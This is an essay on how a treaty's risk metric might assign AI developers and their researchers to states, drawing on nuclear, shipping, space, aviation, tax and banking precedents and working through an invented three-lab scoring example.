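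The second is a set of interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Designers said even their best computer programs were approximations, and that they relied on judgement built up over years of tests. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but failed. Another estimated that a newcomer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful.

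The third is how the bomb spread from country to country. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody on its team had worked at Los Alamos. It needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans and needed five years. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design and still took several years to master it.

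MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge matters a great deal, but their history of nuclear weapons programmes gives only weak support for raising a state's risk score for the researchers it trained. Among the well-documented programmes, only Britain's had much personal contact with an earlier successful team, and it was not noticeably faster than the others, which recreated the skills themselves. The comparison is rough, since each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and Britain had fewer resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledged that some designers had an interest in stressing the need for judgement, because that need was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests.

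An American experiment is evidence for the opposite view. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design but did not build the weapon, and most of the difficulties that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe arose in making the parts.

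AI differs from nuclear weapons in that much of it can be copied. Someone with a bomb design must still build the bomb, but a copy of a model's weights works once loaded onto suitable chips. Some ideas are also easy to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with twenty experts, who noted that a technique as important as the transformer could leak through a conversation at a party. They rated leaks through people as highly feasible even for weak adversaries.

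Economists have good evidence that firms acquire know-how by hiring engineers from more advanced competitors, according to the review in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that non-disclosure agreements do little to prevent this, because they cover specific secrets and not a person's general skill. These findings concern employees who change firms, whereas Plover's forty may have learned only what their universities taught openly. A former OpenAI engineer with no doctorate could be worth more to Plover than several of them.

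People are much harder to compare with the other channels. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) studies how AI staff who change employers affect productivity, but it does not measure collaborations or shared technology platforms. The most direct estimate is a guess by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* puts the value of an insider's private information at about 2.5 months of advance notice. That figure is for information useful to safety research, and information that a rival could use to train a better model may be worth more. But Shlegeris doubts that the companies have many technical secrets, since models with published weights are not far behind the best closed ones.

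Part of the reason is probably distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Papers and published weights also reach every laboratory at once. DeepSeek became a leading developer with a team trained mainly in China, and others can now learn from its papers. Unpublished know-how is often spread across a team, so one person who leaves takes only part of it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how departures interrupt research that depends on long collaboration.

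Researchers therefore seem to matter most for the recent, unpublished engineering knowledge they bring. A metric that raised the United States' risk score for the doctorates Plover's researchers earned there would count old and mostly public knowledge, but leave out the American papers that all 200 researchers have read.

### The state of nationality

A rule based on nationality has a better legal basis, because a state may regulate its own citizens anywhere. In October 2022 the United States forbade "US persons", including American citizens and permanent residents abroad, to help Chinese plants make advanced chips without a licence, even if no American product was involved. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed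 Chinese chip companies, who all had to consider whether they could keep their jobs.

A similar rule for AI would let the United States order Plover's four American citizens to stop work, but not the other 36 people with American doctorates. In this case, nationality is a better guide to the state's power than training is.

A rule that counts researchers by nationality would apply to every state, so the many Chinese citizens in American laboratories would add to China's score. China has little lawful power over their daily work. But if their work increased China's treaty duties, China would have a strong pretext to ask what they were doing, and perhaps to put pressure on their families. The American government would be very unlikely to accept a rule with that effect.

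Citizenship can also change quickly. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, reportedly gave up American citizenship after the 2022 restrictions. If Plover's four Americans did the same, the American count would fall to zero even though nothing at the laboratory had changed.

American law uses more than one definition of a person's country. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) assign the export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian citizen becomes British, the export is to the United Kingdom, even if that person keeps Indian citizenship, according to BIS's *Deemed exports FAQs*. The State Department's separate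 rules for military technology count every citizenship the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, so the same disclosure would be an export to both countries.

BXA, as BIS was formerly called, said the rule exists because working side by side is a very effective way to pass on technical knowledge. The rule requires a licence only when the technology would need one for export to the recipient's country, and it exempts green card holders. It does not regulate hiring. To apply for a licence, the employer submits details of the person's education, jobs, publications and military service, along with a plan for keeping the technology from unauthorised colleagues. BIS's stated policy is to approve applications unless there is an unacceptable risk of diversion.

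The rule does not cover published research or ordinary university teaching, so most of what Plover's forty learned would have needed no licence. This limit is sensible because it restricts access to particular technology without treating a person's whole education as an export. The rule still uses nationality to decide who needs permission.

A treaty could use nationality more narrowly. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to its own citizens abroad, and an AI treaty could likewise require the United States to prosecute any American who joined a forbidden training run at Plover. That duty would depend on what a person does, so a state would take on no extra burden merely because its citizens work in AI.

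### The state of the employer

The third rule would count all 200 researchers towards China. Chinese officials can license Plover, inspect its offices and order it to stop. Plover also provides the computing power, data and engineering talent that make its researchers dangerous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone who has these resources. Likewise, a researcher who has memorised the recipe is valuable only to an employer who has them.

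China could object that it would be assigned all the risk from a capability that American universities helped to create. That is true, but most of the duties under discussion consist of supervising developers, and the United States cannot supervise Plover. Negotiators who wanted to recognise the American contribution could take it into account when deciding who should pay for inspections.

Counting staff at all raises a more serious problem. If the metric already scores Plover's models by the computing power used to train them, that score includes the researchers' work, and adding the researchers separately would count it twice. A headcount would also create the wrong incentives. If Plover hired fifty people to test its models for dangerous behaviour, its staff would grow by a quarter and China's score would rise, although the laboratory would probably be safer.

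Knowing where researchers work is still useful for identifying which offices to inspect and which governments can regulate the research, as with Google DeepMind's staff in London.

### Penalties for teaching and for leaving

Any of these rules would give governments a reason to treat researchers differently. Under the training rule, Plover's forty researchers would count toward the United States' score even if they had stayed in California, so the only sure way to lower that part of its score would be to teach fewer people. Universities would probably turn away foreign students first. That would be a strange result for a country that gains many of its best researchers by teaching foreigners who then stay.

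When the Netherlands carried out the Security Council's resolution on Iran, it barred Iranian nationals from certain courses and research sites unless they had an exemption. Dutch courts found the measure discriminatory, and in 2012 the Supreme Court agreed, because the government had not justified excluding people by nationality alone.

The China Initiative shows how suspicion can spread from a government's conduct to an ethnic group. The US Department of Justice began this programme in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage on China's behalf, but many of its cases against academics were instead about undisclosed funding or affiliations. Of the 148 defendants MIT Technology Review identified in December 2021, 88% were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted by then. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,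 in January 2022, and the department ended the programme a month later.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 American academics of Chinese descent that winter. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and the pandemic had also increased hostility towards Chinese Americans. Still, a policy meant to stop knowledge from reaching China seems to have given some researchers with that knowledge a reason to move there.

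A score that counted nationals abroad would instead give states an incentive to keep them at home. China already restricts the travel of some AI researchers for its own reasons. Since early 2026, its authorities have limited foreign trips by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report. By late September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. This account relies on anonymous sources, but it fits the treatment of Manus's founders.

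China has also published broader rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), officials can stop people from leaving China if they are suspected of breaching export controls or technology trade rules and the breach could threaten the country's industry or technology. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that officials can define such threats vaguely, and that outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only once there are cases. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers may now leave early in their careers, before they become important enough for the government to stop them.

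Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. It permits restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security. A state could argue that stopping one engineer with vital secrets from leaving meets that standard, but a general wish to keep its treaty score low would not justify a restriction. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

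In 1972 the Soviet Union ordered emigrants with higher education to repay the cost of their education, which many could not afford. The United States responded with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which linked trade benefits to freedom of emigration. A treaty that counted emigrants toward a state's risk score would give governments a new reason to bring back such fees.

### The Soviet weapons scientists

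Governments have also tried to influence the movement of scientists by paying them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists were earning little or nothing, and Western governments feared they would sell their skills to states such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid weapons scientists to do civilian research at their own institutes. A similar centre opened in Kyiv.

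There is some evidence that Western grants discouraged Russian scientists from working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a paper published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in one of those countries, and those with Western grants were less willing. But the survey asked about intentions rather than actual moves, and scientists who won grants may have had better prospects anyway. American auditors later found that more than half of the scientists in a related Energy Department programme did not claim any weapons experience.

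It is also unclear how large the danger was. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* suggests that new nuclear programmes did not recruit their staff from unemployed Soviet scientists. The centres may have prevented an exodus, or few scientists may have wanted to leave. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

The governments that feared the harm paid to reduce it, regardless of who had trained the scientists. The Soviet Union had trained them, and it no longer existed. An AI treaty might need a similar fund, because a halt to the training of frontier AI models would leave many highly skilled people without work at the same time, and a government outside the treaty could hire them.

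### A duty to protect knowledge

Researchers' training and nationality should not count toward a state's risk score. The evidence on causation is too weak to set a state's share, the employer's models already reflect the researchers' work, and counting these factors would harm people who have done nothing wrong. Unpublished know-how could spread, but a separate duty would address that risk better.

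Each state could require the developers on its territory to protect unpublished weights, code and training methods. The United States would then be responsible for security at American laboratories, and China for security at Plover. Access should depend on a person's job and on individual vetting, not nationality or ancestry. Anyone could still teach published research. Someone who left a laboratory would still have to keep its secrets, but could live and work anywhere.

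Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The first two are close to good industry practice. The third adds formal classification of sensitive information and programmes to detect insider threats, which they think ordinary companies could probably manage. The top two can involve restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and may need government help. A treaty could reasonably make the third level its general minimum and reserve the top two for specific secrets that would be unusually dangerous if they leaked. Any travel restriction should have a time limit and a right of appeal, and should end when the secret is no longer worth protecting.

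## How could a risk metric divide one company among several states?

A developer's registration, the people who control it, its computers and its staff's offices may each tie it to a different state, even before researchers' training and nationality are considered. A risk metric could assign the developer to one of these states, hold all of them responsible, leave it out of national totals, divide its score among them, or give each state a different duty. Treaties on ships, spacecraft and the climate have already used some of these rules.

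### One home state

Ships can have as many foreign ties as an AI laboratory. In a 1996 paper for climate negotiators, the secretariat of the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) noted that a ship's owner, registry, operator and crewing agency may be in four different countries. The owner may have foreign shareholders, and the crew may come from other countries still.

International law gives each ship one nationality, that of the state whose flag it flies. If a ship switches between two flags for convenience, other states may treat it as having no nationality. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (the UN agency for shipping), explains that each state sets its own conditions for registering ships and must effectively control the ships it registers. Some states accept only ships with local owners or crews, while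 others keep open registries that accept foreign-owned ships.

Open registries now dominate shipping. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) reports that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the three largest registries by carrying capacity at the start of 2026, but owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that only 562 of the 5,124 ships that Greek owners controlled in January 2025 flew the Greek flag.

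The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but no treaty in force defines one. In *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) traces the phrase to the International Law Commission's 1956 draft articles. One common proposal was that most of a ship's owners should live in the flag state, but national practice varied so much that the Commission left the term undefined. A 1986 convention would have set standards for registration, but to take effect it needed 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage, and only fifteen had joined by March 2020.

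In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea weakened the genuine link requirement further. Guinea had argued that it did not have to recognise the tanker *Saiga* as a ship of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because that country had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator. The tribunal held that the genuine link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot use its absence to challenge a registration. If they suspect poor control, they can report it to the flag state.

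Open registries have worked better than their critics expected. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes that a small state can supervise a large fleet through a few offices in major ports and private inspection societies, and can strike bad ships off its register. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one poor mark on the shipping industry's 19 criteria. The greater problem is states that do not want to control their ships. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate that about 600 tankers, roughly 17% of the world's tanker fleet, belong to the "shadow fleet", which often carries sanctioned oil, and argues that some flag states knowingly shelter these ships.

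An offshore territory could try to supervise AI developers in the same way, by hiring inspectors abroad, but the state hosting a data centre can keep those inspectors out. Ships also regularly enter foreign ports, where local officials can detain them if the flag state has been careless, whereas a data centre stays in one place.

Choosing one home state also leaves open which tie should decide. Selin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigation of CO2 emissions from international shipping through national allocation*, calculated each country's shipping emissions under five rules. They estimated 2015 emissions from ships' tracking signals and engine data, and matched each ship to its flag, owner, operator and manager. The owner is the company that ultimately profits from the ship, the operator decides where it sails, and the manager runs it from day to day. For the fifth rule, they used fuel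 sales statistics. The table gives some of their results in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, out of a total of about 660 million.

| Country | Fuel seller | Flag | Owner | Operator | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57 | 61 | 63 | 55 | 59 |
| Greece | 6 | 18 | 79 | 60 | 81 |
| Japan | 14 | 9 | 84 | 68 | 65 |
| Singapore | 141 | 47 | 25 | 39 | 53 |
| United States | 54 | 8 | 51 | 50 | 38 |

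The choice of rule would matter little to China, but Japan's total could be nine times as high under one rule as under another. The flag rule, which assigns a ship's emissions to the state where it is registered, would increase the Marshall Islands' national emissions by 51,203%, although much of the income from those ships goes to owners in richer countries.

Selin and colleagues recommend assigning a ship's emissions to its owner's country, because owners buy the ships and decide whether to install cleaner engines. They note that Heitmann and Khalilian recommended the operator's country in 2011. By the same reasoning as for shipowners, an AI developer would be assigned to the state of whoever approves its largest investments, usually the state where the parent company has its head office.

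### Joint responsibility

Space law can hold several states responsible for the same object. The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971) defines a "launching State" as any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If state P pays state Q to launch a satellite from state S's territory, all three are launching States.

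Suppose the satellite falls on a house in R. R can demand full compensation from P, Q or S without proving that anyone was careless. Whichever state pays can then seek contributions from the other two, and the three may have agreed on their shares in advance. If two states' objects collide and the damage extends to a third state, the convention requires the two to divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how far each was at fault.

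The convention thus uses full counting towards the victim, where each linked state is liable for the full amount, and fractional counting among the launching States, where that amount is divided into shares. An AI treaty could do the same for compensation, so that victims would not have to wait while governments argued about who controlled the developer. Tran also considers liability channelling, a rule in nuclear law that directs claims to a single party, normally the plant's operator. This is simpler, but a victim could get nothing if that party could not pay.

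States have made very little use of the space convention. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. Since the Soviet Union was the only launching State, the case did not test joint liability.

Private launches have exposed a weakness in the definition. In 1999, a joint venture of American, Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian companies began launching satellites from a floating platform in the Pacific, and lawyers disagreed about which states had launched them. The UN General Assembly's 2004 resolution *Application of the concept of the "launching State"* recommended that states license private space companies and make agreements about joint launches. But Ishiyama and Kobata (2024) wrote in *Toward the Clarification of the Concept of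 "State Which Procures the Launching"* that it was still unsettled whether a state is liable when a private company procures the launch. Since nearly all leading AI developers are private, a treaty that copied the definition would have to cover companies explicitly.

### No national home

Under the climate treaties, countries report emissions from the fuel they sell for international shipping and aviation separately from their national totals, so these emissions do not count towards national limits (UNFCCC, *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport*).

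Negotiators looked for a way to assign international aviation emissions to states. The UNFCCC's 1996 paper set out eight options and discussed how each would work for aviation. The last column of the table gives each option's nearest equivalent for AI.

| Option | Comment on aviation | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No allocation | Leaves final responsibility open | Leave developers out of national scores |
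| 2. In proportion to national emissions | Adds about 2% to every country's total | Raise every state's score by the same percentage |
| 3. Country that sells the fuel | Aircraft can refuel elsewhere | Country that sells the computing time |
| 4. Country of the airline, registration or operator | Airlines can move, merge or change leases | Corporate nationality |
| 5. Country of the aircraft's departure or arrival, or both | Requires data on individual flights | Split between the developer's state and the data centre's |
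| 6. Country of the passenger's or cargo's departure or arrival, or both | No system collects the data | Countries where people use the model |
| 7. Country of origin of the passenger or cargo owner | Costly, and no method exists | Users' nationality |
| 8. Country whose airspace the emissions enter | Misses flights over international waters | Location of the data centre |

The negotiators' technical body kept options 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for further work, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*. The agency lists eight questions for judging the options, starting with whether a country could control the emissions assigned to it. Others concern data quality, fairness and whether the method covers everything. These would also be good questions for a risk metric. Option 8 works much better for AI than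 for aviation, because almost every data centre is inside some country's borders.

The governments never agreed on an option. The U.S. Department of State's *Bunker Fuel Emissions* (2000), a briefing paper for American negotiators, says countries could not find a feasible and fair way to allocate emissions from international airspace and waters. It also shows that the European Union and Switzerland favoured allocation, while the United States opposed it because the emissions would then come under the binding limits of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. One U.S. aim was to "stave off any calls for allocation".

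The Kyoto Protocol had instead required richer countries to reduce these emissions through the IMO and its aviation counterpart, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The State Department saw progress in those two bodies as essential to preserving the status quo, since failure would revive demands to allocate the emissions among countries.

*Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, complained that neither the IMO nor ICAO had agreed a single binding measure in almost twelve years. The IMO adopted compulsory efficiency rules for ships in 2011. In 2016 ICAO agreed a scheme in which airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere when the industry's emissions exceed a baseline, but countries do not have to take part until 2027.

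A price on shipping emissions has proved harder to adopt. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft that combined a fuel standard with charges for ships that missed it, but the United States, Saudi Arabia and others blocked its adoption in October. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that another meeting ended on 4 December 2026 without adopting it. Delegates agreed only on an outline for a new text, which would take effect in 2029 and apply to ships from 2030 (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) says that companies missing their targets could invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund, and might earn a return.

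This record has other causes besides the lack of national totals. Oil producers would probably have resisted a carbon price under any accounting rule, and cleaner fuels are still expensive. But no government's climate target became harder to meet when the talks failed. An AI treaty that left multinational developers to a new international body could have the same problem, and those developers might be the largest.

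### Fractional counting

A metric can also divide each developer's score among the states linked to it. The drafters would choose which ties count, give each tie a weight, and work out each state's share of each tie. A state's score is then:

*N*(*i*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *L*(*d*) × Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*(*k*) × *a*(*d*, *k*, *i*)

Here *N*(*i*) is the score of state *i*, *L*(*d*) is the score of developer *d*, *w*(*k*) is the weight of tie *k*, and *a*(*d*, *k*, *i*) is state *i*'s share of that tie. If the weights add up to 1 and the states' shares of each tie also add up to 1, the national scores add up to the sum of the developers' scores.

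The following example is invented. Three laboratories produce 100 units of risk between them.

| | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Place of incorporation | P | R | Q |
| Controlled from | Q, by its parent | S | Q |
| Computing | 80% Q, 20% S | 70% S, 30% P | Q |
| Staff | 60% P, 40% Q | S | Q |

With equal weights, each tie counts for 0.25. Lab 1 is incorporated in P and has 60% of its staff there, so P receives 40 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 16 units from Lab 1. P also has 30% of Lab 2's computing, which adds 30 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 2.25 units, for a total of 18.25.

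| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Control | 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Computing | 9 | 62 | 0 | 29 | 100 |
| Staff's place of work | 24 | 46 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Equal weights | 18.25 | 52 | 7.5 | 22.25 | 100 |
| Full counting | 70 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 240 |

Including staff here does not count their work twice, because the metric uses their location only to divide the laboratory's existing score among states.

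Equal weights are as much a choice as any others. Q and S score lowest under the incorporation test, P scores lowest under the control test, and R scores lowest under every test except incorporation. Moving a tenth of the total weight from control to incorporation would take 4 units from Q and 3 from S, and give 4 to P and 3 to R. Better data could correct the finding that 80% of Lab 1's computing is in Q, but it could not show that computing deserves a quarter of the weight. The weights depend on how much negotiators care about profit, contribution to capability and the power to regulate, and on which governments have the most bargaining power.

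American states have faced the same question in taxing companies. A model law of 1957 divided a company's profit among states according to its property, payroll and sales, weighted equally. Many states later gave sales more weight, and most states that tax corporate income now use sales alone, partly because a formula based on payroll penalises firms for hiring locally. States do not have to use the same formula. In 1978 the Supreme Court let Iowa keep a formula based only on sales, although Illinois used three factors and both states could tax some of the same profit.

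A treaty would therefore need one set of weights for everyone. It should also average computing shares over several years, because a developer can move its next training run more easily than its offices. Even then, the second decimal place in P's 18.25 means very little, because the figure depends on estimated inputs and negotiated weights.

### Separate duties

The remaining rule doesn't divide a number at all. It gives each duty to the state that can perform it.

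Aviation offers a precedent for dividing responsibility between states. The state where an aircraft is registered is normally responsible for its safety, which is awkward when a foreign airline leases the aircraft and flies it far away. Since 1997, Article 83 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, has let the state of registration transfer some of its safety duties to the airline's state by agreement.

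For AI, the duties could fall as follows:

| Duty | State responsible | Lab 1 | Lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the machines and stop a forbidden training run | Location of the computers | Q and S | S and P |
| Make the company report its plans and obey limits | Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Q | S |
| Inspect research offices and protect whistleblowers | Staff's place of work | P and Q | S |
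| Keep records of owners and directors | Incorporation | P | R |

(The table assumes that the people who control Lab 2 from S also have their headquarters there.)

If the computers belong to a cloud company from another country, that country may have some power over them too. Richardson and colleagues suggest that data-centre operators could keep records, check what developers say about their computing use, and enforce rules. The operator's home state could require its companies to do this abroad, though the state where the machines stand would still have to carry out physical inspections.

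This rule fits existing law well and makes most disputes about a developer's "true" nationality unnecessary. P can inspect Lab 1's office in P without first accepting that Lab 1 is a P company. The main difficulty is coordination. If inspectors in P find evidence of a forbidden training run in S, they have to tell S quickly, and S has to trust them. The rule also does not determine how much each state should pay.

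### When double counting matters

Full counting gives P, Q and S 70 units each, and the world total becomes 240. This multiple counting is harmless when assigning a duty to inspect, because a second inspector may catch something the first missed or chose to overlook.

The choice between full and fractional counting matters when states share a fixed cost. Suppose an international inspectorate needs $100 million a year. If each state paid $1 million per unit, fractional counting would raise $100 million, but full counting would raise $240 million. Dividing each state's full count by 240 to set its share would bring the total back to $100 million, but P and Q would still pay $29.2 million each, although P has much weaker ties to the laboratories. Under fractional counting with equal weights, P would pay $18.25 million and Q $52 million.

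The counting method also affects which states cross a threshold. If heavier duties began at 50 units, full counting would impose them on three of the four states, while equal weights would impose them only on Q. Double counting can also exaggerate progress. If Lab 1 reduced its risk by 10 units, P, Q and S could each report a reduction of 10, and the treaty's records would show a total reduction of 30.

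If the metric counts a company in full for every state it has ties to, one rented server in state R would make R responsible for all of Lab 1's risk. Requiring a minimum share, such as 10% of a developer's computing or staff, would prevent this, but developers might then keep their share in a state just below the threshold.

### How gaps arise

The opposite problem occurs when states use different tests. If R counts only companies managed in R, and S counts only companies registered in S, neither counts Lab 2. The official world total falls from 100 to 70, even though both governments followed their own rules.

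When states use different tests for tax residence, a company can be resident in none of them. American law treated a company as American if it was formed in the United States, while Irish law at the time usually based residence on where a company was managed. In 2013 a US Senate inquiry reported that an Apple subsidiary formed in Ireland and run from the United States was resident for tax in neither country. The subsidiary had recorded about $30 billion of income in four years.

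Gaps in supervision can be more dangerous. Regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in July 1991 after discovering an enormous fraud. The group had a holding company in Luxembourg, main banks registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and managers who ran much of the business from London. No single authority supervised all of it. In 1992 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, set a minimum standard that one capable home authority should supervise each international bank as a whole. A host country that considers the home authority inadequate can restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

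A treaty can close such gaps by including a common test in its text and requiring any state that disclaims a developer to name the state it thinks is responsible. The developer should stay in the first state's total until the named state accepts responsibility or a treaty body decides. Otherwise, a government could lower its score by starting a dispute.

### A default order of tests

Even with separate duties, each developer needs a lead state to receive its reports, coordinate inspections and include it in any national score. For each model, the metric should find the lead state of the developer that trained it, not of the cloud company that rented out the machines. One possible order is:

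1. The lead state is where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, meaning the place where the people who approve large training runs and budgets mainly work.
2. If no one state has most of those people, it is the state where the person or group that controls most of the votes lives.
3. If nobody has such control, or the controllers live in different states, it is the state with the largest share of the developer's training computation over the past three years.
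4. The place of incorporation decides only if the other tests give no answer.

If two states have equally strong claims at any step, the one with more of the developer's computing should lead. If that does not settle the matter, they could have 90 days to choose between themselves. A United Nations convention on registering space objects provides a model, as it requires joint launching States to agree which of them will register the object. Until the two states agree, both should supervise the developer in full and each should bear half of the developer's share of any fixed cost, so that neither can gain by refusing to decide.

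In the invented example, this order assigns Labs 1 and 3 to Q and Lab 2 to S, as the control test does. P receives no score even though most of Lab 1's staff are there, so it would still need its own duty to inspect their office.

MiniMax is a real test case, with a Cayman parent and managers in Shanghai. The first step makes China the lead state, so nobody has to trace shareholders or decide whether the United Kingdom is responsible for a Cayman company. The result is the same for Alibaba. Equal weights would instead give the Cayman Islands a quarter of each company's score merely because the parent is registered there.

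Suppose MiniMax then rented chips in Malaysia. China would remain the lead state, and Malaysia would inspect the machines. If the treaty covered the Cayman Islands, officials there would supply information about MiniMax's owners.

A harder case would arise if MiniMax's top executives moved to Singapore while most of its engineers stayed in Shanghai. The first step could make Singapore the lead state, even though China had more power over the daily work. The treaty could require executives to work in the new country for a year before the lead state changes, and inspectors could check tax and travel records to confirm that they had. China would still have to police the offices and computers in Shanghai. After the Manus case, Beijing might well object to a rule that let a developer leave this way, though it might also welcome the lower score.

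The order should not depend on which states have joined the treaty. If China stayed out, another state linked to MiniMax could take over any duties it could perform, but it should not inherit China's score, because that would penalise states for joining.

### Regulating companies directly

Governments could avoid much of this by writing rules for developers instead of scoring states. Only a few companies train the most capable models. A treaty could require each of them to obtain a licence, report large training runs and admit inspectors, on the same terms everywhere. The danger depends on what each company builds and how carefully it works, and national totals hide those differences. If the score were based on computing, Q could face heavier duties than S even if Lab 2 were the only reckless laboratory. Companies might also prefer direct rules. Selin and colleagues note that shipping firms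 often oppose new regulation but would rather have one global standard than many local ones.

This is a good objection, and it seems right for licensing, reporting and inspection. Because treaties bind states, each developer needs a supervising state, but the order of tests can identify that state without a score.

A better reply is that a government whose score included its developers would gain from making them safer, provided the metric gave credit for safety and did not count only computing. Selin and colleagues argue similarly that adding shipping emissions to national totals would give governments a stronger reason to work with the industry on reducing them, and that the totals would then fall as ships became cleaner. But nobody has tried this with shipping, and the flag rule shows how badly it could work if the score went to a state with little influence over the industry.

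Risk scores are also useful for dividing an AI inspectorate's costs among states, but national income would be a simpler basis. The United Nations divides its regular budget mainly by national income, with discounts for poorer countries, and an inspectorate could do the same without assigning companies to states. Risk scores would be fairer if those who create more risk should pay more, but governments would have to decide whether the added fairness was worth years of argument over the weights.
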